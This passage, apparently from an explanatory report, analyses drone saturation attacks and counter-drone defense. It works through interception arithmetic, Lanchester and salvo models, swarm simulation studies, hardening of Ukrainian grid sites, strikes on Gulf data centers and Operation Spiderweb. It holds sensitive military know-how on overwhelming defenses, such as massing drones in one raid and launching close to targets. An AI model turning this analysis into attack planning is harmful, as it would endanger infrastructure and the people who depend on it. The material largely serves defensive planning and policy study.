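drones through = drones attacking − 0.8 × (drones attacking or 40, whichever is smaller)

| Drones attacking | Interceptions attempted | Drones stopped | Drones through | Share through | Attacker's cost per drone through |
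|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 20% | $175,000 |
| 60 | 40 | 32 | 28 | 47% | $75,000 |
| 120 | 40 | 32 | 88 | 73% | $48,000 |

Each of the first 40 drones has a one-in-five chance of getting through, and every drone after that gets through. The last column, based on the $35,000 Shahed, shows why an attacker would rather save up for one large raid than send several small ones.

The site's record against small raids is a poor guide to how it would do in a large one. Its crews could stop 80 percent of the drones in every small raid for a year and then stop only 27 percent in a raid of 120. Against 30 drones, they would probably do better than the table suggests, because they would have 10 attempts left over. If they had time to shoot again at the 6 they missed, only about one would hit the site.

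Once a site is saturated, adding attempts to stop drones can help more than making each attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose 120 drones attack and the defense can make 40 attempts, each with an 80 percent chance of success. Raising that chance to 100 percent would stop 8 more drones, while adding another 40 attempts at 80 percent would stop 32 more.

Ammunition limits the number of attempts, and so does time:

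attempts = number of crews × time available ÷ time each interception takes

Ten crews that each need 3 minutes per interception can make 40 attempts in 12 minutes. If faster drones cut the available time to 6 minutes, the same crews can make only 20 attempts, and 14 drones from a raid of 30 get through instead of 6. If the 120 drones arrived in three groups of 40, with time for the crews to reload in between, about 24 would get through, compared with 88 if they all arrived together. Russian drones that straggle in after a long flight give defenders some of that reloading time.

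### Lanchester's laws and Hughes's salvo equations

Military analysts have more general models of how the numbers on each side affect the outcome of a fight. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), a US Army War College article, applies two of them to cheap drones.

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out the first during World War I. In a gun battle where everyone can aim at everyone else, each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting. If there are D defenders and A attackers, and each defender destroys d attackers per minute while each attacker destroys a defenders, the defenders win if:

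d × D² > a × A²

A numerical advantage compounds because a larger force does more damage each minute and so faces fewer enemies in the next. If 100 fighters meet 50 equally good ones, the larger side wins with about 87 left. Doubling a force's size quadruples its strength, while doubling the effectiveness of its weapons only doubles it, so the practical advice is to concentrate forces.

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, noticed that missiles don't fit this model because they arrive in a group, or salvo. The defenders shoot down as many as they can, and the rest hit more or less at once. In a simple form:

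ships disabled = (missiles on target − missiles the defenders can shoot down) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

If ten ships can each shoot down 3 missiles and each take 2 hits to disable, a salvo of 30 disables none of them, a salvo of 40 disables 5, and a salvo of 50 disables all 10. The same calculation applies to the saturated site, except that the target is fixed and doesn't shoot back at the attacker's bases.

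According to Davis, Hughes had set out to argue for a fleet of fewer, more capable ships but found instead that a weaker force that spread out and struck first could destroy a stronger one. Davis classes drones as salvo weapons and concludes that armies within their reach should disperse, then concentrate briefly to take or hold an objective once they have suppressed the enemy's drones. A tank company can follow that advice, but a power station can't disperse when an attack is coming. Unless someone spread its equipment out years earlier, its defenders face Hughes's threshold and can't use dispersal to counter it.

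### When the attacker can choose the site

Most defenders have more than one site to protect. Suppose there are ten like the one above, each with 40 attempts. An attacker who sends 12 drones to each site gets 24 through in total. If all 120 go to one site, 88 get through, and the other nine sites never use their 360 attempts.

To hold the leakage to 24 wherever the attack falls, the defender needs 120 attempts at each of the ten sites, or 1,200 in all. At $5,000 per interceptor, that costs $6 million, compared with $4.2 million for the attacker's Shaheds. The defender spends more even though each interceptor costs a seventh as much as a Shahed. This comparison slightly overstates the defender's burden because unused interceptors can be kept for the next raid, but crews have to be on duty at all ten sites the whole time.

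Weapons with a longer range reduce the problem because nearby sites can share them. An interceptor that can fly 25 kilometers may cover every important site in a small city, so that five sites share 120 interception attempts instead of needing 600. C4ISRNet reports that Ukrainian networks are starting to share defenses this way, with crews passing a target to one another as it crosses sectors. Two cities 300 kilometers apart still can't share these interceptors.

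A defender who can't cover every site can do better by being unpredictable. If one guard protects two equally valuable sites and always stands at the same one, the attacker goes to the other, but if the guard picks a site at random each day, the attacker has an even chance of getting caught. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game on a city map. The defender commits to a partly random plan, and the attacker picks the best response, knowing the odds but not where the defending drones are. The method divides the city into neighborhoods, works out the best play for one attacking and one defending drone in each, and then calculates how often each neighborhood should get a defender.

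Mutzari and colleagues tested the method on the street maps of 80 real cities, with randomly assigned target values and usually four drones on each side. Compared with a simpler rule that sends each defender after the nearest attacker, the method reduced expected damage by an average factor of 2.84. In six cities where seven security officials had rated the targets, the gain was smaller, averaging 34 percent. In a closer study of one large city, adding defenders protected the top-rated targets well but those in the second tier less well. The researchers attribute the difference to attackers switching to less protected places.

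Some of the model's assumptions favor the defender. A defending drone always destroys an attacker it meets. Each attacker can strike up to four times, and the defender learns where it is after the first strike, so part of the benefit comes from catching it before the second. That part of the benefit disappears against a one-way attack drone, which strikes only once.

The defender also has to guess what the attacker wants. The officials rated power plants 5 out of 5 and sports arenas 3, but an attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible might rate the arenas higher. The method kept its advantage when the ratings were wrong by 10 percent, but this error would be much larger.

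### What happens when both sides spend more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in several kinds of conflict, proportional increases in spending by both sides favor the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so the money spent finishing it adds far more protection than the money spent starting it.

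Their model of a ground invasion makes this more exact. There are ten points where the attacker might break through. At each point there is a limit to how much force can usefully crowd in, which counts as one unit, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there to get past. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If both sides have the same total force, their formula gives:

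| Total force on each side | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.8 |
| 2 units | 1.2 |
| 4 units | 0.8 |
| 5 units | 0 |

With two units each, the attacker can put a full unit at each of two points where the defender has only a fifth of a unit. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough force at any of them to overcome it. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "defensive saturation". It is almost the reverse of the saturation described above, because here the defender has filled all the space.

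Missile defense doesn't seem to reach that stage. They use a standard formula for it, in which A is the number of attacking missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is an interceptor's chance of success and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A)

With one interceptor per missile, P at 80 percent and Q at 100 percent, 10 missiles produce 2 hits, 100 produce 20 and 1,000 produce 200. Damage grows a hundredfold even though the share of missiles that hit stays at 20 percent. A defender can't prevent this by launching huge numbers of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. In Ukraine, hits similarly rose roughly in proportion to Shahed launches up to early 2025.

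Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might turn out differently. Defending drones could hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers one after another, so a large enough swarm might close off the airspace around a target. They call this "plausible but far from certain". Today's interceptors usually can't deal with a second attacker because they destroy themselves along with the first. Weapons that fire many times are better suited to this, although Garfinkel and Dafoe caution that their result applies less to a defense that relies mainly on guns.

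By the missile formula, a defender would need about 3.9 interceptors per drone to hold the hits at 2 when 1,000 drones attack instead of 10. At $5,000 each, the interceptors would cost roughly $19 million, still less than the $35 million that the Shaheds cost. Bigger obstacles than money would be finding crews for some 3,900 launches and the risk that the misses would not be independent, as would happen if one radar failed.

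### What recent simulations found

Formulas like these treat all drones as identical and ignore how they move. Three studies from 2026 instead simulated whole swarms, and they give a better idea of what determines the outcome.

In the first, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated 50 to 100 attacking drones flying at a valuable target and 30 to 400 defenders flying out to meet them. Both sides could shoot. The attackers swerved around the defenders, each drone fired at the nearest enemy, and chance decided who was hit. After running many combinations of numbers, weapon ranges and rates of fire, they found that one quantity, the effective size of the attack, predicted the result. When the defenders' range is at least about 0.6 times the attackers', it is roughly:

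effective size = attackers × 5e^(−1.8 × defender's range ÷ attacker's range) × (attacker's rate of fire ÷ defender's rate of fire)^0.6

The defender needs about twice that many drones to win. Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between two defending drones against 50 attackers. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two-thirds of their range, while the other has the same rate of fire and range as the attackers. By the formula, the defender needs about 99 of the first or 83 of the second, so the longer-range drone is the better buy unless its price is over 20 percent higher. Doubling the rate of fire reduces the number of defenders needed by only about a third, so a slow-firing drone that is cheap enough to buy in quantity may be a better choice than a more capable one.

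Below a critical weapon range, however, the defense collapses. The effective size of the attacking swarm grows 10 to 100 times, probably because the attackers can swerve around the defenders without coming into range. Clark and colleagues didn't expect a sharp limit, because nothing in their weapon model changes suddenly with distance. They warn that the result is specific to this scenario, which assumes, among other things, that the attackers shoot back. So far, only some Russian drones do.

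In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) kept the attack at 50 drones, varied the number of defenders from 1 to 70, and calculated the best flight paths for each number. As defenders were added, the target's chance of destruction stayed near 100% and then dropped steeply to almost zero. The table shows how many defenders it took to reach almost zero under two ways of approximating the drones' losses.

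| How the model treats a damaged side | Attackers have 10% more range | Defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone's influence fades as its chance of survival falls | 52 | 37 |
| Each drone drops out when its chance of survival falls to half | 65 | 30 |

A small change in weapon range raises or lowers the number of drones needed by 15 to 35. A defender a few drones short of the threshold loses the target, and the two approximations give different thresholds. It is therefore sensible to buy extra drones, even though they will look like waste most of the time.

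An earlier kind of model gave a requirement of 21 in both cases. It let defenders that were almost certainly destroyed keep driving attackers away, an error that Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding". They checked the two newer versions against 200 random simulations at each of four points and found good agreement. They used no data from real drones and assumed that the defender knew the attackers' tactics and weapons. They say the numbers are not force requirements for any real engagement.

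The third study looks at tactics. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated 8 to 12 intruders attacking several sites, against 10 to 16 faster defenders. A trial counted as a success only if the defenders stopped every intruder. Against intruders that made evasive turns, Allen found:

| Defenders' tactics | Chance of stopping every intruder |
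|---|---|
| Each defender chases the nearest intruder | 14.6% |
| A coordinator tries to assign someone to every intruder | 94.6% |
| The same, with flight paths that anticipate a clever opponent | 96.8% |

The first tactic stopped 80.2 percent of the intruders, but at that rate, at least one of about ten intruders nearly always gets through. If a target can't survive a single hit, the defense has to stop every drone. A defense that stops each drone 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, stops every drone in 60 percent of 10-drone raids and in fewer than 1 percent of 100-drone raids.

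Most of Allen's improvement came from the coordinator. The game theory added 2.2 percentage points, reducing failures from about one raid in 19 to one in 31. That gain seems to be real, because Allen ran both tactics on the same 500 scenarios and calculated a 99.9 percent probability that the game theory tactic was better. It may not carry over to the field, because the simulation was simplified. The coordinator always knew where every drone was and could always reach every defender. The drones flew at a single height, and the intruders never reacted to the defenders. In a typical chase from behind, the simulation counted an interception from about 75 meters away, but real interceptors have to get much closer. Allen also left out intruders faster than the defenders, because the simulation would have given meaningless results, so the findings don't cover the jets, which are the case Ukraine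 most needs help with.

### Do cheap drones favor the attacker?

Scholars were arguing about whether drones had revolutionized war before Russia began launching Shaheds by the thousands. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara and colleagues (2022) studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming and need support from other forces to be effective. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, and argue that drones do best against an enemy who is bad at it.

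Ukraine's experience supports part of this argument. Ukraine got good at finding drones, and by May 2026 it was stopping 95 percent of them. But the drones that mattered most in the earlier wars were larger and scarcer than the ones Russia now sends, and an argument about whether a drone can survive air defenses is weaker when the attacker expects to lose most of its drones.

Davis thinks that asking whether drones favor attack or defense misses the point, because cheap drones endanger either side's forces when they gather in one place. Davis calculates that one Javelin, the US Army's shoulder-fired antitank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones, which would score 13 hits even if only one in ten succeeded. This is the cost-per-kill calculation from the attacker's side, and it has the same gaps, since it leaves out the pilots and any drones that jammers stop before they get near a tank.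 Davis may well be right about armies, but for a city that only wants to avoid being hit, the distinction between attack and defense is still the one that matters.

A more optimistic argument is that spending on defense restores the balance. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would buy any protection that cost less than the ships. When accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to kill a president, governments responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. On this view, forecasts of disaster go wrong by assuming that attackers will keep improving while defenders don't. Supporters also point out that the death rate from war shows no clear long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite enormous changes in weapons.

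The death rate is weak evidence. It may mostly reflect how many losses countries will accept before they stop fighting, and a steady average over six centuries can include terrible decades. It also leaves out other costs, such as factories that nobody builds because they would be too easy to destroy.

The argument about spending is better, but it works best for targets that are few and very valuable. Presidents get armored cars because everyone knows who the target is. Suppose instead that one raid a year does $50 million of damage to one of 10,000 similar sites, and nobody can predict which. The expected loss at each site is $5,000 a year, enough to buy one interceptor drone but not to pay someone to fly it. It would be rational to leave all the sites undefended and accept the raid.

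Spending also takes time to have an effect. Ukraine needed about 17 months to restore much of the balance against mass Shahed raids, and drones kept hitting targets in the meantime. Spending after a single surprise attack comes too late to stop it.

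## Hardening the sites that drones would attack

No defense stops every drone, so the owners of likely targets also try to limit the damage from each hit. Ukrainian officials call this passive protection. A wall, for example, can protect a site without having to detect or hit the drone, and it works equally well whether a pilot or software is steering.

### Walls, nets and other passive measures

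A net or cage can catch a small FPV drone, as the nets over front-line roads do. Against a Shahed, it mainly makes the warhead explode before it touches the wall behind, which helps because blast pressure drops quickly with distance. By a standard engineering rule, the distance at which an explosion produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads Ukraine's Restoration Agency, a state construction body, told 112.ua that Shaheds used to carry 40 to 50 kilograms of explosive and now carry up to 90. If the explosive doubles, the net has to stand about 26 percent farther from the wall to keep the peak pressure there the same. The larger blast's pressure also lasts longer, so the wall may need to be thicker.

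Sandbags and earth banks stop fragments, and reinforced concrete can survive a direct hit. Burying equipment protects it best but costs the most. Decoys can protect things that move, such as radars, because the attacker may not know which one is real. They do little to protect a power station that has been on maps for decades. Its owner can instead spread the equipment over several places or keep spare parts and repair crews ready.

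### Ukraine's three levels of protection

Russia began its mass strikes on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022. Its first targets were high-voltage substations, where transformers change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances. A substation can cover several dozen hectares, so Ukraine's government chose to put concrete only around the largest transformers, which are the hardest to replace. In 2023 it divided the work between the Restoration Agency and Ukrenergo, the state grid operator.

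Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, said in Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes* that the first level was for near misses and the second for direct hits by Shaheds. The number of first-level sites in the table comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025). The other figures come from *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Business Censor, with prices converted at 47 hryvnias to the dollar.

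| Level | Construction | Designed to withstand | Price | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbags and wire cages full of rock | Blast and fragments from a near miss | – | 90 sites by September 2025 |
| 2 | Reinforced concrete around one transformer | A direct hit by a Shahed | Up to $2.6 million on average at Ukrenergo, $4–11 million at the Restoration Agency | 69 transformers sheltered and connected by October 2025 |
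| 3 | A very large permanent structure | A direct hit by some missiles | About $95 million per substation | None finished |

The third level failed because of its cost. Foreign partners wouldn't pay for an untested design, and work at most sites stopped in 2024 with the structures 10 to 56 percent complete. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research center, says in Komersant's *Ukraine’s energy vulnerability* that protecting a substation this way costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside, and he would rather buy spare equipment.

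Second-level shelters were affordable but slow to build. Ukrenergo started on them in the second half of 2023 but didn't agree on a full list of requirements with the emergency service until August 2024. According to Ukrainian News, crews also have to switch off the equipment while they build around it, which cuts power to customers. Corruption added to the delays, and a parliamentary commission found that the Restoration Agency was paying three to four times the market price. In November 2026 the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported that builders had finished none of the 26 shelters planned for energy sites in the Kyiv region.

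The program now covers water, heating and gas as well as electricity. According to h.ua's *Захист інфраструктури України потребує ще 60 млрд грн* (2026), work at 601 sites was 72 percent complete in late October, but only 109 shelters were finished. Completing the work and starting the next group of sites would cost another 60 billion hryvnias, or about $1.3 billion.

Ukrenergo has also begun to bury substations. By February 2026 it had one in an underground bunker and was working on a second, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. At $30 million each, burying its nearly 100 key substations would cost about $3 billion. Moving a site underground takes one and a half to two years, according to h.ua's *Захист 607 об'єктів критичної інфраструктури в Україні* (2026).

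### How the shelters performed

Second-level shelters have worked well against Shaheds. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said in January 2026 that some had withstood up to 20 hits, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026). That number may be too high. Sukhomlyn described a substation that Russia attacked with up to 20 Shaheds a day. Five or six hit, damaging the outer net but not the concrete. If both officials meant the same place, 20 was the number of drones launched. Kharchenko, who complains that too few sites have shelters, visited a sheltered site that six Shaheds had attacked overnight and found it still running in the morning.

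Missiles are harder for shelters to withstand than drones. By October 2025, the parliamentary commission knew of one missile that had pierced a second-level shelter and destroyed the transformer inside. Shmyhal later said that a ballistic missile had hit only one piece of protected equipment in six months (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). This is weak evidence that the concrete stops missiles, because Russia may have aimed them elsewhere.

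The shelters protected the equipment inside them, but much of the grid had no shelter. Texty quotes Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, as saying in November 2026 that Russia no longer tries to break the concrete and instead sends jet-powered Shaheds at transformers protected only by sandbags. Russia has also turned to railway substations and the small substations of regional power companies. Between the start of September and October 30, it damaged more than 800 pieces of energy equipment.

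Sources disagree about how much remains unprotected. Shmyhal said in January that virtually all substations had second-level protection, and in October that 235 transformers had it. Nahorniak says only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers do. Ukrenergo has 84 substations with two or three transformers each, sometimes more, so a third would be roughly 56 to 84 transformers. That range includes the 69 counted in October 2025, although builders have had a year since then to add more. Shmyhal's 235 would be nearly all of Ukrenergo's transformers, unless it includes other companies' transformers. Officials may also differ on whether a substation with one sheltered transformer out of three counts as protected.

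### Spares and smaller power plants

Large thermal power plants are too big to enclose. Sukhomlyn estimated that covering one would require a structure like the one over the ruined reactor at Chornobyl and take about five years. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, therefore concentrates on fast repairs and spent almost 10 billion hryvnias on them from 2022 to 2024.

Fast repairs depend on having spare parts. Aris (2026) writes in *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* that a transformer takes months to replace. Ukrenergo keeps two to three times the standard reserve of high-voltage equipment, but most regional companies have very little. They also had no legal way to pay for shelters, because the regulator did not let them include that cost in their prices. Kharchenko said in 2025 that a director who built one anyway would go to prison.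 The government has since paid for shelters at more than 100 regional sites.

Ukraine is also building many small power plants so that no single hit takes out much capacity. h.ua lists 343 small thermal generating sites, many still unfinished, with a planned capacity of almost 3.2 gigawatts, or about 9 megawatts each on average. An attacker would have to destroy more than 20 of them to remove as much capacity as one 200-megawatt unit at a large plant. But this leaves 343 sites to guard, and all of them need working substations to deliver their power.

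### Nuclear plants, fuel and chemicals

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down. Plants have backup diesel generators, but losing the grid connection removes an important safety margin. The substations next to the plants therefore matter as much to safety as the thick concrete around the reactors.

Ukraine was slow to protect these substations. Energoatom, the state nuclear company, signed its first contracts for shelters at three plants in October 2024, two years after the mass strikes began. The contracts totaled about 6.9 billion hryvnias. Anti-corruption investigators later released recordings in which people connected to the company discussed raising their kickback on such work from 10 to 15 percent. Energoatom keeps its progress secret, but Aris reported in August 2026 that the substations were still largely unprotected.

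There is much less public evidence about fuel and chemical sites. Iran targeted its neighbors' refineries and oil exports during the 2026 war, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Fuel depot owners can space tanks apart and put earth banks around them so that a fire doesn't spread. Spare parts and repair crews help little with toxic chemicals, because the main harm comes from the leak. The most reliable protection is probably to store less of the chemical or replace it with something safer.

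### Data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian Shaheds hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Later drone strikes damaged its Bahrain operations again.

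AWS already had a form of dispersal, since it divides each region into zones, separate data centers that back one another up. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this failed because the attack damaged several sites at once. Two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired, according to Nation Thailand. If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together in about one week in 3,400. That calculation doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose to hit several zones at once.

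Recovery took far longer than it does at a Ukrainian substation with a spare transformer. In September, AWS said it couldn't restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026), and some customers had permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). A copy in a distant region would have saved the data, but not the local computing capacity.

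The response was mostly discussion and relocation. Amazon asked the Emirati and Bahraini governments for stronger defenses, according to Statement's *Middle East*, and told customers to move their data elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that by September the Emirates was considering underground data centers. A bunker developer quoted in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* says a hardened underground center in the United States costs over $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as an ordinary one. For a center of 100,000 square feet, the difference is about $100 million, which would buy 20,000 interceptor drones at $5,000 each, not including the crews to fly them.

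### Another wall or another interceptor crew?

The choice depends on what a hit would cost and how many hits to expect:

loss per hit = price of new equipment + cost of the outage per day × days to repair

saving = expected hits × share of hits prevented × loss per hit

A power company with $3 million to spend could buy one second-level shelter, which Shmyhal says costs just under that amount, according to the news agency UNN. In this hypothetical case, the same money could instead pay for an interceptor crew, with its sensors and drones, for three years. If a new transformer costs $4 million, replacing it takes 180 days, and each day without it costs $100,000, then each destructive hit costs $22 million. The shelter would prevent 95 percent of the losses at one transformer, while the crew would stop 60 percent of the drones at every site within its range.

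| | One key substation | Ten small substations near one another |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive hits expected in three years | 2 | 2 in total, 0.2 at each |
| Expected loss without protection | $44 million | $44 million |
| Saved by one shelter | $42 million | $4 million |
| Saved by one crew | $26 million | $26 million |

The shelter is the better buy when hits are concentrated on the key substation, and the crew is better when they are spread across the ten small ones. Buying both isn't worthwhile in either case. Adding a crew after sheltering the key substation would save only another $1.3 million, and adding a shelter at any one of the small substations when the crew is already guarding them would save $1.7 million.

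A spare transformer may be a better first purchase than the shelter or the crew. If it cuts the repair to a week, the first hit costs about $4.7 million instead of $22 million, and the company would have had to buy a replacement after that hit anyway. With enough spares, the company saves as much on every later hit. The shelter and the crew are then worth much less, but each still saves more than it costs at a site that suits it.

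The expected number of hits is the hardest figure to estimate. Shmyhal counted more than 350 attacks on energy infrastructure in about two months. Spread evenly over the 601 sites in the protection program, that would be about 3.5 attacks per site per year, but Russia doesn't spread them evenly and many do little damage. A country at peace has no such record, but it can work out how many hits it would have to expect to justify the cost. In this example, the shelter pays for itself if the company expects at least 0.14 destructive hits over the shelter's lifetime, or 0.67 if it has spares. Estonia evidently thought the risk was high enough, since Aris reports that the country began adding concrete to its grid in March 2026 after a drone hit a power plant.

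The example overstates the value of both purchases. A large raid would overwhelm the crew, which would stop far fewer than 60 percent of the drones. The shelter saves the company money, but the country gains much less if Russia attacks a neighbor's transformer instead.

Shelters and interceptors make up for each other's weaknesses at sites valuable enough to have both. In simulations in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026), interceptor drones stopped 99.9 percent of a swarm with perfect sensors and 85.6 percent with imperfect ones. The simulated interceptors were always faster than the attackers, but Ukraine's older interceptors are not faster than jet-powered drones. At 85.6 percent, about 3 drones in 20 would still get through. One of them could destroy an unprotected transformer, whereas second-level shelters have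 survived five or six hits in a day.

### What concrete can't protect

Concrete shelters provide less protection as warheads get heavier. According to h.ua, jet-powered drones and ballistic missiles may already be making earlier designs less effective. Shmyhal says protected sites can recover from a ballistic missile strike within a week, but experts told Focus that second-level shelters don't stop such missiles. Both could be right if the shelters limit the damage from near misses. Ukraine's air defenses stop few ballistic missiles, so they can't compensate for the shelters' weakness against them.

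Repeated strikes also wear a shelter down, so a site that can survive six hits in one night may not survive six hits every night for a week. The outer net usually fails first, and if crews don't replace it before the next raid, the next warhead will explode against the concrete. Choussat similarly argues that a net over a street offers little protection to the people below once it has a hole in it.

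Those repairs put people in the open. Russian strikes have hit the shelter construction sites about 500 times and injured about 40 builders, and others have died. A transformer can stay in a concrete shelter permanently, but the people who maintain it and the city that uses its electricity can't.

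## Protecting a country at peace from a surprise attack

Being at war makes some parts of air defense easier. In Ukraine, crews are on duty every night, airliners stay away, and most long-range drones come from known directions after a long flight. In a country at peace, an attacker can choose the day and launch close to the target, among ordinary traffic. People who notice a strange drone will usually assume it belongs to a hobbyist.

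### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small FPV drones launched from trucks parked nearby. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the nearest base was about 470 kilometers from Ukraine and the farthest, in Siberia, more than 4,000. The attack took about 18 months to prepare. Russia was already at war, but it seems to have assumed that its most distant bases were safe, and many of its bombers were parked in the open, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (Global Rift, 2026). The attack is therefore reasonable evidence of what can happen to a country that isn't expecting one.

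Estimates of the damage from Operation Spiderweb vary. Ukraine counted 41 aircraft hit, and President Zelenskyy said half of them were beyond repair, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* (2025). US officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirm 15 destroyed aircraft and that drone footage shows up to 23 affected. Some disagreement is expected because a drone's video ends at impact and satellite images can miss small holes.

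Even the lowest estimate, 10 aircraft destroyed, is a heavy loss. Russia had 126 bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, so if all 10 were bombers, it lost 8 percent of them in one afternoon. Two of the three bomber types are no longer in production. At $600 to $1,000 each, the drones cost $70,000 to $117,000 in total. That figure excludes a year and a half of work by an intelligence service. CEPA's *The Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* credits the success to careful planning as well as cheap technology.

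Russian air defenses, including Pantsir and S-300 missile systems, failed to stop the drones mainly because they took off so close to their targets. A drone launched 5 kilometers from a base and flying at 100 kilometers per hour arrives in 3 minutes. A jet-powered drone flying 4,000 kilometers at 500 kilometers per hour would take 8 hours, giving crews along the way many chances to detect it. Russia said it repelled the attacks at two of the bases, but satellite images and videos suggest damage to two radar planes at one of them.

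CSIS recommends measures closer to the target, such as stronger hangars, jamming and constant surveillance of the surrounding area, because more air defense at the border wouldn't have helped. It also recommends keeping attackers off mobile networks, since Ukrainian pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile networks. But cutting off mobile service would also block emergency calls, and it wouldn't stop a drone that needs no pilot.

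Another option is to search trucks. Roads carry about 70 percent of Russia's cargo, and CEPA's *The Kremlin Snared by the Spider’s Web* calls the cost of delaying and inspecting that cargo immense. If a country has a million truck trips a day and each search takes 15 minutes, searching every truck would take about 31,000 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the vehicles that park near important sites would be much cheaper, but guards would have to watch a large area outside each site's fence.

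Israel used a similar method against Iran in the same month. The Insider reports that Israeli intelligence set up a drone base inside Iran and used launchers disguised as civilian trucks. *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes the columnist Max Boot, who asks what would prevent China from doing the same to US air bases. Perhaps little at a base's perimeter would prevent it. But national intelligence services carried out both known attacks, so these cases are weaker evidence that a small group could do it.

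It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the attack on Russia. Zelenskyy said each drone had its own operator. One of the two CSIS analyses says the drones found and struck targets independently. The other says AI probably assisted the pilots, but nobody has publicly confirmed autonomous strikes. If every drone did have a pilot, better software could remove the need for more than 100 skilled people.

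### What armed groups and criminals have done

Armed groups have used drones for about a decade. The Islamic State used drones to drop small bombs on its opponents in Mosul, Iraq. In January 2018, according to Russia's defense ministry, 13 drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russian forces shot down seven and took control of the other six.

The attacks have since become more frequent. CSIS reports that one US Army brigade faced 170 drone attacks between August 2023 and April 2024, a period when Iranian-backed militias were attacking US bases in the Middle East. That is about 19 a month, and the total is less than the number of Shaheds Russia launched at Ukraine on an average day in October 2026. The US military can handle so few attacks with expensive weapons. Stopping 170 drones with one US Coyote interceptor each, at $130,000 per interceptor, would cost $22 million.

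Criminals mostly use drones for surveillance and smuggling, but some also use them as weapons. Mexico's army counted 107 attacks with bomb-dropping drones in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. Cartels also fly drones along the US border, where a US military task force warned that these operations "get more creative every day" (Vincent (2026), in *Cartel drone ops on the U.S.-Mexico border ‘get more creative every day’*). The US Army was testing defenses there in October (Blake (2026), in *US Army tests counter-drone tech at Mexican border*).

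AI makes some steps of an attack easier. A pilot who controls a drone by radio usually has to be within about a dozen miles of it, and the signal can reveal the pilot's location. TWZ points out that a drone that picks its own targets needs no pilot or control signal, and expects this technology to reach non-state groups. Police would then have no transmission to trace, and the attacker could be far away when the drone takes off. Making drones cooperate as a swarm is considerably harder than having each search its own area.

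AI does less to help a group obtain explosives, move equipment or test it without attracting attention. Vernon (2024), in *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)*, argues that AI targeting, specialized parts and cheap interceptors may favor organizations with real factories. Vernon notes that Hamas had early success on October 7, 2023, but didn't have enough drones to sustain it. The point about factories still holds, but the one about AI targeting has weakened, because the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia cost only a few hundred dollars.

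### Drones over bases and airports

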